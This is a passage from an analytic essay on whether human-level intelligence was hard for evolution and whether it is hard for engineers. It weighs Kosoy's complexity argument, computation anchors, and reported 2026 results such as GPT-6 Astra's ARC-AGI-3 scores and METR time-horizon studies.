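The reason for expecting H to be rare comes from the theory of computation. Kosoy conjectures that highly intelligent programs have high Levin-Kolmogorov complexity. For a program $x$, this is

$$\min_q\,[\text{length}(q)+\log(\text{running time of }q)],$$

where $q$ ranges over all the programs that produce $x$. Each additional bit of this complexity roughly doubles the time that an exhaustive search needs to find $x$. The design would not have to be long to be out of reach. If each of the $10^{40}$ creatures in Baum's highest estimate had tried a different random version of H, evolution could have expected to find one of about 133 bits, or 17 characters of text. To make success as rare as under Hard Intelligence, where one living planet in $10^{1000}$ succeeds, H would need about 3,450 bits, or some 430 characters. These sizes assume that H is useless until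 it is complete. If partial versions help, selection can build something far longer.

The argument is weakest where it infers that what was difficult for evolution will be difficult for engineers. In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, several people object that finding the best solution to a problem can be intractable while finding a good one is easy. For example, finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities can be intractable, but simple methods find routes that are good enough for practical use. Kosoy grants that human-level intelligence might be feasible even if difficulty grows exponentially with the level of intelligence. The essayist Gwern makes the related point that, with such growth, each further gain in intelligence takes more computation but progress doesn't stop. Kosoy replies that the brain's methods may be so particular that nobody could invent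 them without copying the brain.

One commenter argued from the AI of the time that Kosoy was wrong to place the hard step between chimpanzees and humans. Computers could play chess and plan deliveries, which chimpanzees can't do, but could not match a dog at recognising objects or moving through a forest. Getting from worm to ape therefore seemed harder for engineers than getting from ape to human. The examples are now out of date, but they illustrate that engineers need not meet the difficulties in the order that evolution did. Kosoy replied that the existence of a hard step was more certain than its location, and later called the post's treatment of selection effects badly oversimplified.

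If Kosoy is right, engineers could still copy H. They could improve the E of an existing brain, or extract H from it and write a new E. Another commenter observed that even if evolution found the mechanism by a fluke, it now works reliably, since every child's brain develops from a few tens of thousands of genes. Engineers who understood that process would not have to repeat the search that produced it.

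### Which combinations remain possible

If intelligence is easy for evolution, so that $p$ is close to 1, that limits how difficult it can be for engineers. With enough computation, they could simulate one planet's history and expect to succeed, unless computers can't reproduce something essential about brains or their surroundings. But engineers might never have that much computation, so intelligence could be easy for evolution and still out of reach for them in practice.

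Intelligence can also be very hard for evolution to produce but manageable for engineers. This would be true if intelligence was improbable mostly because complex cells are unlikely to evolve or oxygen was scarce, or if selection rarely favours larger brains. Even a step that engineers have to repeat could be manageable if they can reward partial success where natural selection could not.

Intelligence is extraordinarily hard for both evolution and engineers only if evolution needed extraordinary luck in a step that engineers can't skip or make much easier with better tests. Intelligent animals make it unlikely that evolution needed such luck between the wormlike ancestor we share with octopuses and minds like an ape's, so the main candidates are neurons and the final change to human minds. Someone who has taken account of those animals might still give Hard Intelligence a probability of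 40%, with 20% for difficulty before the wormlike ancestor and 20% for difficulty after minds like an ape's. If they attribute a quarter of the earlier 20% to neurons, the probability that the luck was in something engineers need is 25% (5% for neurons plus 20% for the final change). The probability that engineers can't succeed is lower still, because they may find a design that evolution never tried or copy the one in the human brain.

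## What the AI systems built so far add

In September 2026, some people in the AI industry said they had built general intelligence. Even if they are right, their success is mostly evidence about $e$, the fraction of civilisations that build general intelligence within a century of their first computers. It is weaker evidence about $p$, the fraction of planets with life that produce general intelligence. The best new evidence about $p$ would be a second planet where general intelligence arose independently, and nobody has found one. In this section, intelligence is difficult if $e$ is small or if building it takes an enormous amount of computation.

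We would exist whether or not the engineers had succeeded, so the selection effect that obscures $p$ doesn't apply to $e$. With the same prior over thirty powers of ten as before, one success would raise the probability that $e$ exceeds 0.1 from 1/30 to 0.9. That success would change our estimate of $p$ only if whatever makes intelligence hard to evolve would also have stopped the engineers.

### A model that learns unfamiliar games

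The boldest claims concern GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Much of the evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the aim and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games, but earlier in 2026 AI models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models.

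Astra's score depends on its harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that a similar change of harness also raised the score of Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

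The Standard harness is fairer for comparing models. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including its publisher, The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The 99.9% seems more relevant to estimating how hard intelligence is to build, because engineers can use whatever memory works, and people also remember their earlier thoughts while they play. ARC Prize still expects a true general intelligence to solve the games without the adapter.

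Astra also needed little experience of each game. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the adapter Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. It kept track of the games in a compact algebraic shorthand that it invented as it played. Its results on this test contradicted ARC Prize's expectation that machines would need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. However, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike many other problems.

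### Long tasks and poor judgement

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests them on tasks that people have also done. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long people take to do them. For leading models, the horizon has recently doubled about every four months. The measure is fairly stable. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

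But a steady rise in the time horizon doesn't mean steady progress towards general intelligence. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the systems than shorter ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

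In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

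Companies' internal data may show a similar weakness. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that data from OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons in real work. He says that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Everyday work involves missing context and changing instructions, so a shorter horizon there doesn't by itself show that the models reason badly, although a general intelligence would have to cope with such conditions.

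### Whether Astra counts

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that the company's launch page didn't make that claim, and Brockman left others to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived, Roytburg reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest in the claim.

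ARC Prize calls Astra meaningful progress but says it is not claiming that the model is AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance and is pleased that it builds symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had long recommended. He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended tasks. As far as he knew, no AI system had yet managed any of the ten tasks in a bet he made in 2024 with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of those tasks would require something closer to superintelligence, and that critics keep raising the standard for AGI.

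Reliability is a stronger objection, since it doesn't depend on how high one sets the standard. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Astra's overall score was no higher than its predecessor's. Astra did worse on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Its rate of made-up answers on one test fell from 92% to 51%, a large improvement but still a high rate. Learning a new game faster than most people while losing track of a long document is an odd mix of abilities by human standards.

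The computer scientist Yann LeCun is among the critics who think large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that a machine must learn how the world works from perception, and that text is a poor substitute. If he is right, today's models may be like chess programs, whose methods don't extend to other tasks. Astra's success with unfamiliar games is some evidence against that comparison, because no chess program could have learned them.

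The evidence doesn't show that Astra can match people across nearly all the domains in which they reason, mainly because such systems sometimes show poor judgement and are unreliable. But its abilities are too broad to dismiss it as a narrow tool, so it is worth working out what would follow if it can match people that broadly and what would follow if it can't.

### Fourteen orders of magnitude

Cotra's evolution anchor is about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing in AI, has estimated the computation used to train many models, and its largest estimate is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. The anchor is about 200 trillion times larger.

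Astra's training probably used more. Axios reports that it was OpenAI's largest run so far, with more than 100,000 processors, but doesn't give the total computation. If 100,000 processors each performed $10^{15}$ operations per second for 100 days, they would have done about $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which leaves the gap at 14 orders of magnitude.

The final training run is only part of the search. Evolution's total computation includes all its failures, so the engineers' total should include their failed experiments and perhaps their own thinking. The table gives rough figures, assuming a human brain performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second.

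| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | $10^{24}$ |
| Largest training run with an Epoch estimate | $5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Astra's training, on the assumptions above | $9 \times 10^{26}$ |
| A million researchers' brains over a year | $3 \times 10^{28}$ |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ |

Even if failed experiments used a thousand times as much computation as the largest run, the total would be more than 10 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

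If the current systems are generally intelligent, or need only modest improvements, the anchor was an extremely loose upper bound on the computation needed by engineers who have human knowledge to work with. Shulman and Bostrom could only guess how much less computation engineers might need than natural selection. The current systems would provide a first measurement of that reduction, though it wouldn't separate how much came from better search and how much from human data. Forecasters would also no longer need evolution as evidence that AI is feasible, though astronomers would still want to know how lucky evolution had been.

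If current systems aren't close to general intelligence, that is only weak evidence that the task is very difficult. The anchor gave no reason to expect success with $10^{27}$ FLOP, and a run this small could fail even if evolution needed no luck to find intelligence. Failure would be more informative if the same weaknesses remained after engineers had increased the computation by many orders of magnitude. That would suggest that they were searching among the wrong designs.

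### Built by one intelligence from the writings of many

A second case has to be independent of the first, and AI systems are not, because humans designed them and trained them largely on human writing. As evidence about $p$, a language model is more like a human colony on another planet than like a civilisation that evolved separately.

Besides facts, human text contains proofs, plans, arguments and corrections, and a model that learns to predict the next word has to reproduce some of the reasoning behind them. Suppose a model learns from ten trillion words, each of which took one second to write. If a brain does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, the writers' brains did $10^{28}$ FLOP while producing the training data, about 20 times as much as the largest training run in Epoch's estimates. This figure excludes the evolution of those brains and the development of language, writing and mathematics.

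Newer models also depend on older ones. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation of how the AI company Anthropic uses its own systems in research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, although human researchers remain in control. If AI systems eventually design their successors unaided, intelligence will be easier to build for a civilisation that already has such machines, but a planet of microbes will be no more likely to produce a civilisation.

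$e$ could be close to 1 even if $p$ is $10^{-1000}$, because the two quantities describe different starting points. Every civilisation that can measure $e$ has already passed all the steps that determine $p$.

### Learning without human examples

Some systems learn without human examples, which makes them a better comparison with evolution. In 2017 the company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it could beat a champion program at each game. A later system, Dreamer, learned to obtain diamonds in the computer game Minecraft without watching anyone play. Obtaining them requires a long series of steps, such as making tools to mine the materials for better tools.

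These results show that trial and error can produce great skill without an intelligent example to copy. But people still chose the learning rules and the goals. Dreamer received a reward for each of twelve items on the way to a diamond, and natural selection often can't reward partial success this way. Both systems are also far narrower than a language model, and AlphaZero can only play board games.

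Language models now combine the two methods. They first learn from text, then learn by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America reports that this second stage has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In 2025, a system called Absolute Zero generated its own programming problems for this stage, and training on them also improved its mathematics. It needed no human-written problems for this stage, but its starting model had already learned from human text.

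This may explain why the models are strongest in programming and mathematics, where they can find methods that no person showed them. In matters of judgement, they still depend on human examples and marking. None of these systems has come near developing general intelligence in a simulated world without any human text. One that did would be much closer to a second case, and would show that learning from scratch can produce general intelligence, at least with learning rules designed by humans.

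### Which kinds of luck become less likely

The AI systems built so far affect the probability of Hard Intelligence only where the difficulty lies in something that engineers also had to find. The table assumes that people agree on what current systems can do.

| Where evolution may have needed luck | If AI is, or nearly is, generally intelligent | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Life, complex cells, oxygen | no change | no change |
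| Details of neurons that simple models leave out | much less likely | slightly less likely |
| A reasoning algorithm hard to find even with human examples | much less likely | slightly less likely |
| A reasoning algorithm easy to find only with human examples | little change | little change |
| Selection that seldom favours larger brains | no change | no change |

The first row follows from what the engineers started with. They already existed and had computers and electricity, and this would be true whether life starts on every suitable planet or on one in $10^{100}$. A working AI is equally probable in both cases, so it isn't evidence for either.

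Artificial neural networks consist of very simple units, so whatever they can do doesn't require the finer details of real neurons. Present systems already handle language, write programs and learn new games, which is some evidence that general intelligence doesn't require those details either. They are weaker evidence about coping with the physical world, where animals have had much more practice.

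The reasoning algorithm, Kosoy's hard module H, would need only about 3,450 bits to be as rare as Hard Intelligence requires, and any large collection of human text contains far more information than that. So a network might acquire something like H by learning to imitate people who have it. Training improves a network gradually, so this would work only if partial versions of H already improve its predictions of text. The human examples may allow gradual progress toward H that was never possible for natural selection.

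A generally intelligent language model would be strong evidence against the idea that general intelligence requires an algorithm that is useless until complete, however the system is trained. It would be much weaker evidence against the idea that it requires an algorithm that human examples make easier to learn. Similarly, models that learned to use language from trillions of words provide little evidence about how likely apes were to invent it.

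Continuing the earlier example, suppose someone gives Hard Intelligence a probability of 40%, with 25% for luck in something engineers need and 15% for luck in steps they can skip. If general AI ruled out the whole 25%, the remaining 15% and the 60% for Non-hard Intelligence would be scaled up to total 100%, leaving Hard Intelligence at 20%. From this starting point, the evidence could justify at most that reduction, and the dependence on human examples makes the true reduction smaller. The probability that the luck came in an early step, such as complex cells, would rise from 15% towards 20%.

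### How far informed people still differ

Some people think general AI has already arrived, and Brockman thinks it may have, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, written after METR's report on Anthropic, Zvi Mowshowitz says that by naive extrapolation, AI systems that fully automate their own improvement are less than a year away. That would require the recent acceleration to continue, and he lists several ways it might not.

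In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues counted leaders of frontier AI companies among the credible forecasters who expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power pointed to the 2030s. Estimates from surveys, markets and computing trends have all moved earlier, so the shift is harder to dismiss as a quirk of one method. But all the methods have significant limitations, and the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check their calibration.

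Much of the spread in forecasts comes from differing definitions. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Rewording a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. Opinions also change quickly. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the result of a similar survey the year before.

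Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from different expectations about how well progress on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks, which no AI system has yet clearly shown.
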